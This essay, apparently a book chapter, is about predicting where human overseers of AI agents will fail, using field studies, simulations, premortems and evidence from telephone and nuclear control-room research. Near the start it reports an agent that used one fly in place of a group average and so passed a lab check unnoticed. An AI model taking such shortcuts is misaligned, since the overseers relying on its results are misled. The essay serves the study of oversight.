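### Studying early users

If another organisation already uses similar agents, an analyst can study its staff. Passi and Singh, for example, did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way scientists would accept.

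One task used video recordings of fruit flies. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the agent's answer was close enough to the correct one to pass the laboratory's test. The scientists discovered what the agent had done only when they reviewed its steps.

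Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looks at a graph of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, because that is how flies walk. But Ryo also described a fault that this graph would not reveal. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label may shift by one video frame, even though the program runs without errors.

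An analyst could have learned about the numbering fault without studying any agents, because human programmers make the same mistake. I doubt interviews with biologists would have revealed the other fault, since a trained colleague would be unlikely to use one fly to represent all of them. But a biologist could have stated the rule the agent broke, which was to average each fly separately. The analyst needs that rule to recognise the fault, so studying early users adds to interviews with experts but does not replace them.

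Early use of agents also provides numbers for calculating workload. Passi and Singh describe a study in which a team of five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour just to read them.

However, the laboratory is not a typical workplace, because its scientists were testing the agents and reviewed each run afterwards. They therefore had a reason to look beyond a correct answer, which a scientist who only wanted the result might have accepted. The fieldwork gives good examples of faults that overseers could miss, but it does not show how often they would miss them. So far, there is little other fieldwork to compare it with.

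### Simulating the agent

A company that has designed the overseer's screen but has no agent yet can use a person or a simple script to simulate the agent. Designers call this a Wizard of Oz study. The overseer sees requests on the planned screen and approves or refuses them, while the researchers control the content of the requests. Anthropic did something similar with a single request when it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a dangerous command.

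Unlike the still radar pictures, a simulation can run in real time. An analyst can time each review, make two agents ask for approval at once, and see whether the overseer notices a fault that nobody has pointed out. Scripting the agent's requests makes comparisons fair because every overseer gets the same ones, but a script can't answer an unexpected question. A person playing the agent can, though probably more slowly than an agent would and in a different style.

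The main weakness is that the stand-in makes only the mistakes somebody has thought of. A researcher who had never heard of an agent using one fly to represent a group would be unlikely to script that mistake.

Rare faults also take a long time to simulate. If 1 payment in 200 is faulty and each review takes a minute, an overseer would need about 67 hours to encounter 20 faults. Researchers could instead show 20 people 200 payments each, with one fault per person, which would take each person less than three and a half hours. But they would learn little about any individual, and nothing about how the same people would behave after months in the job.

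Dekker and Woods argue that simulating a system that does not exist yet requires problems that represent the future system's weaknesses and participants with real expertise, but not realistic-looking equipment. This is reasonable for studying how people weigh a difficult decision, but less convincing for studying what they overlook, because that may depend on the exact wording of a request or on which window is open. For example, a pencil drawing of the screen would not be enough to test whether a clerk notices a changed account number.

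### The premortem

Some of the missing ideas about faults could come from a premortem, which Klein and Kahneman both recommend. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) argues that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice their doubts while there is still time to change the plan. In a premortem, the leader therefore tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Each member writes down possible reasons alone, and they then take turns reading one out until all the reasons are recorded. In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples, in which a previously silent team member said during the exercise that a military planning program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

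Pink, who writes about business and behaviour, reports that the premortem is Kahneman's top technique for reducing bias. The evidence is weaker than these endorsements suggest. Klein cites an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) on prospective hindsight, or imagining that a future event has already happened. According to Klein, it made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

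The experiment did not show this. Collins points out that people who imagined an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than those who imagined it as possible, but that the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. A team that lists 13 reasons for failure instead of 10 gains nothing if the extra three are wrong.

A study by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), also described by Collins, comes closer to testing the quality of the ideas. They asked 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and the others brainstormed. An expert panel rated the ideas without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were better at identifying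 serious risks that the people on that project had missed.

This is encouraging evidence that a premortem can reveal failures that planners overlook. But the 101 people formed only about 20 teams, and all the teams worked on the same plan. We also don't know how many of their other warnings would have been false alarms.

Premortems could also mislead an analyst about the causes of failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less overconfident but more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck. They did no more to improve their results than people in the other groups. The participants worked alone on their own predictions and goals, so project teams may behave differently.

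If project teams do the same, a team planning an invoice system may blame the failure on clever criminals or a bad model without mentioning that its own overseer approved the payment. An analyst could counter this by adding a question to the exercise: "Which request did the overseer approve, and what was on the screen at the time?"

### An invented example: six agents that pay invoices

In this invented example, a building company plans to have six AI agents process its suppliers' invoices. Each agent will compare an invoice with the order and the delivery record, then ask an overseer, an experienced accounts clerk, to approve the payment. The company has a design for the overseer's screen but has not bought the agents.

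An analyst interviews several accounts clerks about the cues they use and holds a premortem with the project team. During the premortem, someone mentions that suppliers often send the same invoice twice, and that two agents might each receive a copy. The analyst then compares the cues with the planned screen and draws up a table of cognitive demands.

| Decision | Cue needed | Does the screen show it? | Predicted breakdown |
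|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept a supplier's new bank details | The result of a call to the supplier's old phone number | No, only the agent's note that the details are "verified" | Missing evidence: the overseer approves a criminal's account |
| Whether to pay an invoice that another agent has already paid | The earlier payment for the same work | No, each agent's payments appear in a separate window | Missing evidence: the overseer pays twice |
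| Which request to review first at the end of the month | The amount and due date of every waiting request | Only after opening each request | Overload: the overseer hurries and misses faults |
| Whether to pay more than the agreed price | The price on the order and on the invoice | Yes, side by side | None: the overseer copes |

The entry on overload also uses a workload calculation. The company expects each agent to run for 20 minutes between requests on a normal day but only 8 minutes at the end of the month. If a proper review takes 3 minutes, fan-out falls from 7.7 agents to 3.7, so one person can oversee six agents for most of the month but not at the end.

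The prediction that the overseer "pays twice" is still too vague to test, because it does not specify how often this will happen or under what conditions. If one clerk in ten made the mistake, the analyst could claim success, and so could a critic. A better version would be:

*In their first session with the planned screen, experienced accounts clerks will approve at least 60% of invoices that a different agent paid earlier that week. If each request also lists recent payments to the same supplier, they will approve no more than 20%.*

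The company can test this before it buys any agents. It recruits 40 clerks and gives half of them the planned screen and half the screen with the list. A script then sends each clerk 100 requests, one of which is a duplicate. If the true approval rate with the planned screen is 60% or higher, there is at most a 2% chance that 7 or fewer of the 20 clerks will approve the duplicate. A result that low would be strong evidence against the prediction.

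The analyst could also be right about the failure but wrong about its cause. Suppose 14 of the 20 clerks approve the duplicate with the planned screen, and 13 of the 20 with the list. Supplying the missing cue then makes almost no difference, so its absence can't be the main problem. The clerks may not be reading the requests, in which case redesigning the screen would waste the company's money.

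The percentages are the analyst's judgement, and other analysts might choose different ones, but the analyst must write them down before the test. The prediction covers only a first session. Clerks who catch the duplicate on their first day may miss one six months later, after thousands of harmless requests.

### Do only real trials count?

A sceptic could reply that none of this work shows what will happen when real agents start paying real invoices. Richard and colleagues' review of military testing supports this view. They argue that a test result applies to a system in use only if the test matches that use in the ways that matter, and that this is unlikely with agents. Agents choose their own tools and sources of information and may keep memories from earlier tasks, and a system may add new agents after it has passed its tests. They conclude that some evidence can come only from the system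 in service. A script that sends 100 invoices is even less like the real system than the tests they reviewed.

I think the sceptic is right about failure rates. A company can't know how many duplicates its overseer will miss in the sixth month until it counts the misses that month.

But the same argument weakens trials with the real system. According to Richard and colleagues, an agent that keeps memories is different from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. A trial in March may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in September. They suggest deciding in advance when the evidence from a test will expire. They also think testers can support narrow claims, such as how a system behaves within a limited set of tasks, even when they can't support broad ones.

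Trials also work badly if nobody knows which weaknesses to test. Richard and colleagues warn that collecting evidence without first stating a claim leads to unfocused testing, and to data that satisfy a procedure without helping anyone to judge the system. Suppose that 1 invoice in 2,000 is a duplicate that reaches a different agent. A trial with 1,000 real invoices has a 61% chance of containing no such duplicates, so it could end with a perfect record even if the overseer would approve every duplicate. If the analyst has already identified duplicates as a weak point, the company can plant some among the trial invoices.

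Waiting for a trial also makes changes harder. Dekker and Woods studied air traffic control before the details of the new system were settled because they thought researchers lose influence over a design as it develops. While the screen is only a drawing, the building company can add a list of recent payments in an afternoon. By the time it has six working agents, it may have signed a contract for the software and moved its other accounts clerks to different jobs.

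## Have predictions from task analysis come true?

Changing a screen while it is still a drawing helps the building company only if the analyst is right about where its overseer will fail. Much of the research on task analysis, which goes back decades, supports other claims. Some studies show that people learn more from courses based on task analysis, and others test whether different analysts reach the same conclusions. A company about to put agents to work needs to know whether people fail where an analyst says they will. Researchers have tested this with telephone operators and nuclear power plant crews.

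### Better courses

Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) combined 20 studies that compared courses built on cognitive task analysis with courses built in other ways. The studies contained 56 comparisons, with an average effect of g = 0.87. Hedges's g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

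Researchers also shrink the result slightly when samples are small. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.87 means trainees on the new course score 8.7 points higher on average. If scores are normally distributed, the average trainee on the new course would outscore 81% of trainees on the other course.

That is a large effect, but it varies a lot between methods. Only 4 of the 56 comparisons involved the critical decision method, and they averaged 0.33. A different interview method averaged 1.60 over 11 comparisons. In the remaining 41, the researchers did not name their method. Four comparisons are too few to show that the critical decision method is worse, especially as the courses covered different subjects, but the large overall average is also weak evidence of how well it works.

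A very effective course does not show that anyone predicted the trainees' mistakes. Experts who describe their work unaided leave out many steps, so a course that restores them will probably help trainees even if the analyst doesn't know which steps they would have got wrong.

False alarms also do little harm in a course. Suppose the web shop's developer takes a course that teaches 20 checks, 15 of which the developer would have done anyway. The developer loses an hour or two but still scores better on the test because of the other five. If an analyst told the shop that overseers would fail at all 20 points, the shop would redesign 15 screens unnecessarily. To test whether task analysis can predict mistakes, researchers would have to write down which mistakes untrained people will make before watching them work.

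### Do different analysts find the same weak points?

If two analysts study the same job and list different weak points, the forecast a company gets depends on which one it hires. Even if they agree, they may both have made the same mistake.

Militello and colleagues looked for agreement among the graduate students who tried their shorter interview method. They sorted the entries in the students' tables into eight kinds of thinking, including collecting information, diagnosis and planning. Every student who had interviewed fire commanders had entries on reading the situation and on planning, and all but one had entries on collecting information. Militello and colleagues concluded that the students consistently found similar things.

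The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students had been told to concentrate on "size-up", the stage at which a commander collects information, reads the situation and makes a plan. That instruction alone would have produced much of the agreement. The students did not consistently find anything in the other five categories, which included diagnosis and prediction.

A forecast needs agreement about particular difficulties, but the researchers had to give up measuring this agreement. Raters could not reliably tell whether entries such as one student's "look of the smoke" and another's "color and movement of smoke" meant the same thing. Analysts who forecast oversight failures could avoid this problem by marking steps on a shared, numbered list.

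They would still need a sensible measure of agreement. Two analysts who each mark 5 steps out of 50, and have no marked step in common, still agree about 40 steps, or 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Two fire instructors agreed 88% of the time about whether the students' learning objectives were accurate. One of them judged 92% of the objectives from students who had used the method to be accurate. If both instructors approved 92% of all the objectives, they would agree 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of the time by chance, and κ would be only about 0.17. The instructors may have agreed so often mainly because they approved almost everything.

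There is some evidence that the critical decision method gives stable results. Militello cites a 1987 study by Taynor and colleagues in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after their first interview. Researchers have also found that different coders classify the same interview similarly. But people can repeat a mistaken memory consistently, and coders who read the same transcript don't have to find the incident or think of the questions. Neither result shows that two analysts who started from scratch would predict the same failures.

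Militello argues that reliability measures designed for experiments are difficult to apply to interviews. That is fair for a two-hour conversation about a fire, but not for forecasts that name a step and an expected failure, because anyone can check whether two such forecasts agree.

### A correct forecast about telephone operators

New England Telephone was thinking of buying new workstations for the operators who answered when a caller dialled 0. They connected calls and made sure the right person paid. An extra second per call cost the company about $3 million a year. The new workstation filled its screen faster and needed fewer keystrokes for most calls, so a simple calculation suggested it would save a lot of time.

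Gray, John and Atwood (1993), in *Project Ernestine*, made a more careful forecast with a form of task analysis called GOMS. GOMS breaks a job into goals, the small actions that serve them, the usual sequences of those actions, and the rules for choosing between sequences. Gray and colleagues split 15 typical videotaped calls on the old workstation into actions such as hearing a word, moving a finger or reading a code, and gave each action a duration in milliseconds.

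Telephone operators listen, read and type at the same time, so these durations do not simply add up. The length of a call depends on its critical path, the longest chain of actions in which each has to wait for the one before. In an invented call, the customer takes 6 seconds to read out a card number while the operator spends 4 seconds typing. The system then takes 2 seconds to respond, and the operator takes 0.3 seconds to press the key that ends the call:

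call time = max(6, 4) + 2 + 0.3 = 8.3 seconds

Removing a keystroke from the typing saves no time because the operator still has to wait for the customer, but adding a keystroke at the end makes the call longer.

For one kind of call, the new workstation removed two keystrokes near the beginning, when the operator had time to spare, and added one at the end. Its designers had also moved the key that ends a call next to the number keys, to shorten the reach. On the old keyboard, the left hand could move to that key while the right hand was still typing, but on the new one the right hand had to finish typing before it could move to the key.

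Gray and colleagues worked this out from the manufacturer's specifications, without seeing an operator use the new machine. Meanwhile the company ran a four-month trial with real customers and 24 experienced operators on each workstation. Operators on the new machine improved during the first month and then levelled off, so Gray and colleagues compared their forecast with results from the last three months.

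| | Effect of the new workstation on the average call |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation | 4.1 seconds faster |
| GOMS forecast | 0.63 seconds slower |
| Result of the trial | 0.65 seconds slower |

The company had expected the new workstations to save money, but they would have cost almost $2 million more a year to operate. Asking the operators would not have revealed this. *GOMS Meets the Phone Company* reports that everybody who used the new workstations preferred them.

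This result is impressive because the forecast contradicted what almost everyone expected and turned out to be right. But the match to within 0.02 seconds is partly luck. The forecasts for individual call types were wrong by up to 63%, and 8 of the 15 were wrong by more than 20%, but these errors largely cancelled out in the average. The trial also could not measure the difference that precisely. With each call type counted equally, the new workstation was 1.05 seconds slower, and the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 2.1 seconds.

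Predicting which workstation would be faster for each kind of call was harder, and the forecasts were right for 12 of the 15 kinds. The telephone company cared about the average call, but a company that oversees agents needs to know which step will go wrong.

The job was also very routine. The operators handled hundreds of calls a day, followed well-practised sequences of steps and made few mistakes, partly because they could not release a call from the machine until they had entered all the required information. Gray and colleagues forecast how long correct work would take. A modeller could use the same approach to estimate how long an overseer needs for a proper review, but it would not show whether the overseer will notice that a script merges the accounts of couples.

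### Forecasts for nuclear control rooms

Safety engineers in the nuclear industry use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that a control-room crew will fail to complete a particular action in an emergency. Typically, an analyst breaks the crew's response into tasks, judges conditions such as the time available and the quality of the instruments, and converts these judgements into a probability. Most versions of the method were not designed by cognitive task analysts, but they produce forecasts that researchers can check.

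The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported a large international test of such predictions, which it describes in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Thirteen teams of analysts forecast how 14 licensed crews would handle simulated emergencies in Halden, Norway. The crews did not know in advance what the emergencies would be. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the forecasts, and the group that assessed the forecasts finished reviewing them before it saw the results.

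Each emergency had an easy and a hard version. In one emergency, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to find the damaged generator and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this in the easy version. In the hard version, the radiation readings that normally help to identify the leak were missing, and 7 of the 14 crews failed.

In another emergency, the steam generators lose their water supply and begin to boil dry. The crew should start emergency cooling when the water in two of the three generators falls below 12%. In the hard version, two of the three level readings were faulty, so the readings could never show two generators below 12%. Of the ten crews the researchers could analyse, only three started the cooling before the generators were empty. Two of those did so because they had mistakenly let the pressure rise, which met a different condition for starting.

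The seven crews that failed could have seen from trends on the screen that the readings were wrong, but most crews were absorbed in a procedure for restoring the water supply. In the one crew whose success the researchers considered genuine, an operator watched the levels closely. A person overseeing six agents could fail in much the same way, by working conscientiously through one agent's request and missing something odd in another agent's log.

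For the burst-tube emergency, the teams' estimates of the chance of failure on a single action typically differed by a factor of 100, even after the researchers dropped the highest and lowest. One team might estimate 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000. For the loss of water, the estimates usually differed by a factor of ten or slightly more.

The most worrying errors were on the hardest actions, where some teams gave failure probabilities that were much too low. No method was consistently too optimistic or too cautious, so a regulator could not correct a method's results simply by adjusting them up or down. Many teams also ranked the actions in the wrong order of difficulty. Taken together, however, the forecasts put the four hardest actions in the burst-tube emergency in the right order, which suggests that combining several teams' forecasts may help.

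According to the NRC, analysts were optimistic partly because they assumed that detailed emergency procedures would keep crews from making mistakes. They considered the thinking needed to recognise the emergency but often ignored the judgements crews had to make while following the procedure. Other teams described the difficulties correctly but still gave a low probability of failure.

The same thing could happen with a table of cognitive demands, which has no threshold for predicting failure. An analyst could correctly note that the screen hides an account number and still expect the overseer to cope.

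Analysts could also be too pessimistic. Most analysis teams assumed that a crew that had failed to start the emergency cooling in time would probably go on failing. But every crew that missed the deadline started the cooling before the reactor core was damaged. Changes in the plant's condition had given them new information.

With 14 crews, the study can't show whether 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000 was the better forecast for an easy action that every crew completed. If the true chance of failure were 10%, all 14 would still succeed 23% of the time (0.9¹⁴). But the study can reveal a bad forecast for a hard action. If the true chance of failure were 1 in 100, the chance of 7 failures among 14 crews would be less than one in a billion.

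### When the analysts could visit the plant

The analysts in the international study had to work mostly from documents. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a later American study in which nine teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the training staff. This made their work more like cognitive task analysis.

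Four crews then faced three emergencies in the plant's own simulator. All four failed at the hardest action, which followed a loss of cooling water to important pumps. Three failed at the next hardest, and none failed at the other two. Every team of analysts correctly identified the easiest action, and most methods ranked the actions well, with some confusion between the two hardest. With only four actions, though, a random ordering would have a 1 in 24 chance of being completely right.

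Many teams underestimated the difficulty of the action that all four crews failed. Liao and colleagues give two likely reasons. Some teams had not studied closely enough how the emergency would unfold, and others had drawn the wrong conclusions from their interviews with plant staff. Skilled interviewers using the critical decision method might have done better. Even so, the result is direct evidence that analysts can interview knowledgeable people and still be too confident about the hardest part of the job.

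Liao and colleagues could also compare teams that used the same method, which the international study had barely been able to do. These teams' estimates mostly differed by a factor of ten or less. Much of the difference came from choices the methods left open, such as which steps to include in a timeline and whether to assume that a crew would correct its own mistakes. Teams that studied an action in more detail tended to understand it better but did not necessarily produce better estimates.

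The American forecasts disagreed less than the international ones. Liao and colleagues suggest that the visits and the analysts' familiarity with American crews may have helped. Some analysts had also taken part in the earlier study, and most knew its results. If that is why they improved, analysts need quick, clear feedback on their judgements, just as the experts they interview do. An analyst who has predicted oversight failures for ten companies and never checked the results may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

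Control-room crews follow written procedures step by step, but in the hard versions they also had to work out that an instrument was wrong or missing. The forecasts tended to be too optimistic about these harder actions. This mix of routine and judgement makes the crews a better comparison for overseers of agents than telephone operators are. However, a crew in an emergency knows that something has gone wrong, while the web shop's developer has no such warning about the merge.

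### Applying the methods to AI

Some consultants already offer to predict errors in work that people share with AI. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, by the consultant Dominic Furniss, proposes using SHERPA, an established method in which an analyst breaks a job into steps and considers how each could go wrong. Furniss would include the AI system's steps as well as the person's, and add ways the two could fail together. A person might rely too much on the system, misunderstand what it is doing, be unable to take over from it, or find ways around its safeguards.

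Furniss makes a good case for studying how people actually work before introducing AI. In an earlier project in intensive care, he found that nurses sometimes gave urgent medicines without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke the hospital's rules, but experienced nurses judged that waiting could be more dangerous. An AI system designed from the rules might delay treatment or push nurses into a riskier workaround. The nurses were uneasy about management finding out, so an analyst who relied on managers' accounts could have missed the practice.

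The article does not compare any predicted errors with real ones. A checklist of this kind can also generate hundreds of warnings, because six kinds of human-AI failure across 50 steps give an analyst 300 possible failures to consider. If the analyst reports every conceivable one, some will come true, but the company won't know which to fix.

The telephone and nuclear studies do not fill this gap, because none of their forecasts concerned people overseeing AI agents.

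### How to score a forecast

Suppose an analyst studies an oversight job with 50 steps and predicts that overseers will fail at 20 of them. In a trial with planted faults, the overseers fail at 12 steps, 9 of which the analyst had predicted.

| | Overseers failed | Overseers coped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Predicted no failure | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 12 | 38 | 50 |

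The hit rate is 9/12 = 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 11/38 = 29%. Marking 20 steps at random would catch 4.8 of the 12 failures on average, and nine or more only about 0.6% of the time, so the analyst almost certainly had some knowledge of where failures would occur. But with only 12 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is wide, from roughly 47% to 91%.

Marking more steps tends to raise both rates, so it helps to calculate the analyst's sensitivity, d′, which separates skill from willingness to give warnings:

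d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. The analyst's d′ is 0.67 − (−0.56) = 1.23. A more cautious analyst might mark only six steps and be right about five. Her hit rate is 42%, but her false-alarm rate is 3%, so her d′ is 1.73, which means she is better at telling weak steps from sound ones. But a company that acted only on her warnings would miss seven failures, so it would have to decide whether those seven matter more than the effort wasted on checking sound steps.

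Marking steps "fail" or "cope" also hides how sure the analyst is. If analysts give probabilities instead, as the nuclear teams did, researchers can grade the predictions with the Brier score, where lower is better. For each step, they subtract the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) from the predicted probability of failure and square the result, then average the squares over all the steps.

| Forecast for the same 50 steps | Brier score |
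|---|---|
| 24% for every step, which is the overall failure rate | 0.18 |
| 45% for the 20 marked steps, 10% for the rest | 0.15 |
| 95% for the 20 marked steps, 1% for the rest | 0.26 |

The last two forecasts flag the same 20 steps. The confident one scores worse than a forecast that gives every step the same probability, because the analyst was almost certain about 11 failures that never happened. An analyst who is good at finding weak points can still badly mislead a company by overstating their certainty.

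Researchers must also decide beforehand what counts as a failure, since some overseers will catch a fault that others miss. They might say that a step fails if at least 30% of overseers let the fault through. If they chose the threshold after seeing the results, they could make almost any forecast look good.

### A fair contest

In a direct test of the three approaches, interviewers, workload modellers and researchers who study biases would all make forecasts for the same trial before it started. The test could follow the example of the nuclear studies. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* notes that the international test compared forecasts with data, not just one method with another.

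The trial could use the web shop. Overseers would review the work of coding agents on a copy of the shop's systems, so that no faulty script reaches a customer. The job has 50 kinds of step, and the organisers would prepare one fault for each. They should take the faults from records of mistakes that agents have made, and no forecaster should help choose them.

Each approach would prepare in its own way.

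| Approach | Preparation | Example of a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing experts | Interviews with database administrators who will not take part in the trial | "70% will approve the merge, because the request does not show how many accounts it affects" |
| Measuring errors | Earlier experiments, and a small pilot with different faults | "Overseers will miss twice as many faults after 300 harmless requests" |
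| Calculating workload | Agents' logs, and timings from a few practice reviews | "With six agents, misses will double at the steps with the longest scripts" |

The organisers would have to give each kind of failure a chance to occur. Some overseers should supervise one agent and others six, because the workload modellers would have nothing to predict if everyone had only one. Everyone should work for a full day, since habituation would hardly have time to appear in a 20-minute session. The faults should include some that are visible on the screen and some that an overseer could find only by running an extra check.

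Each approach also needs several teams, perhaps three. With only one team, a talented interviewer could make interviews look better than they are. All the teams should get the same number of hours and the same description of the job.

It would be worth asking teams for two sets of forecasts, one from the job description alone and another after seeing the list of faults. If a team thinks of the couples who share an email address before seeing the list, it has shown that it can foresee a danger. A team that recognises the danger only when it sees the list may still be good at judging whether overseers will notice it. Interviewers would probably hope to do well at foreseeing dangers, and experimenters at judging whether overseers will notice them.

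Somebody outside the contest should keep the forecasts sealed until the trial is over. Neither the overseers nor the people who decide whether an overseer caught a fault should know about them. The teams should also have to beat simpler methods, such as giving every step the same probability or asking a few ordinary developers to spend ten minutes guessing which faults people will miss. If the developers do as well as the professional analysts, a company doesn't need to pay for the analysts.

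The organisers should score the teams' reasons as well as their numbers. Each team could name one change that would prevent each failure it predicts, such as showing the number of affected accounts or giving the overseer fewer agents. A follow-up trial could then test some of these changes on new overseers.

For 20 overseers to encounter each of the 50 faults, the organisers have to plant 1,000 faults. With one fault in every 50 requests, the overseers would have to review 50,000 requests. At a minute per request, 100 overseers would each work for a little over eight hours, which would cost about $50,000 in total wages at $60 an hour. They would probably miss more faults on the job than in the trial, because faults are far rarer than one in 50 in most overseers' real work. Testing each fault on 20 people also gives only a rough measurement, since a fault that half of all overseers would miss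 could easily get past anywhere from 6 to 14 of them.
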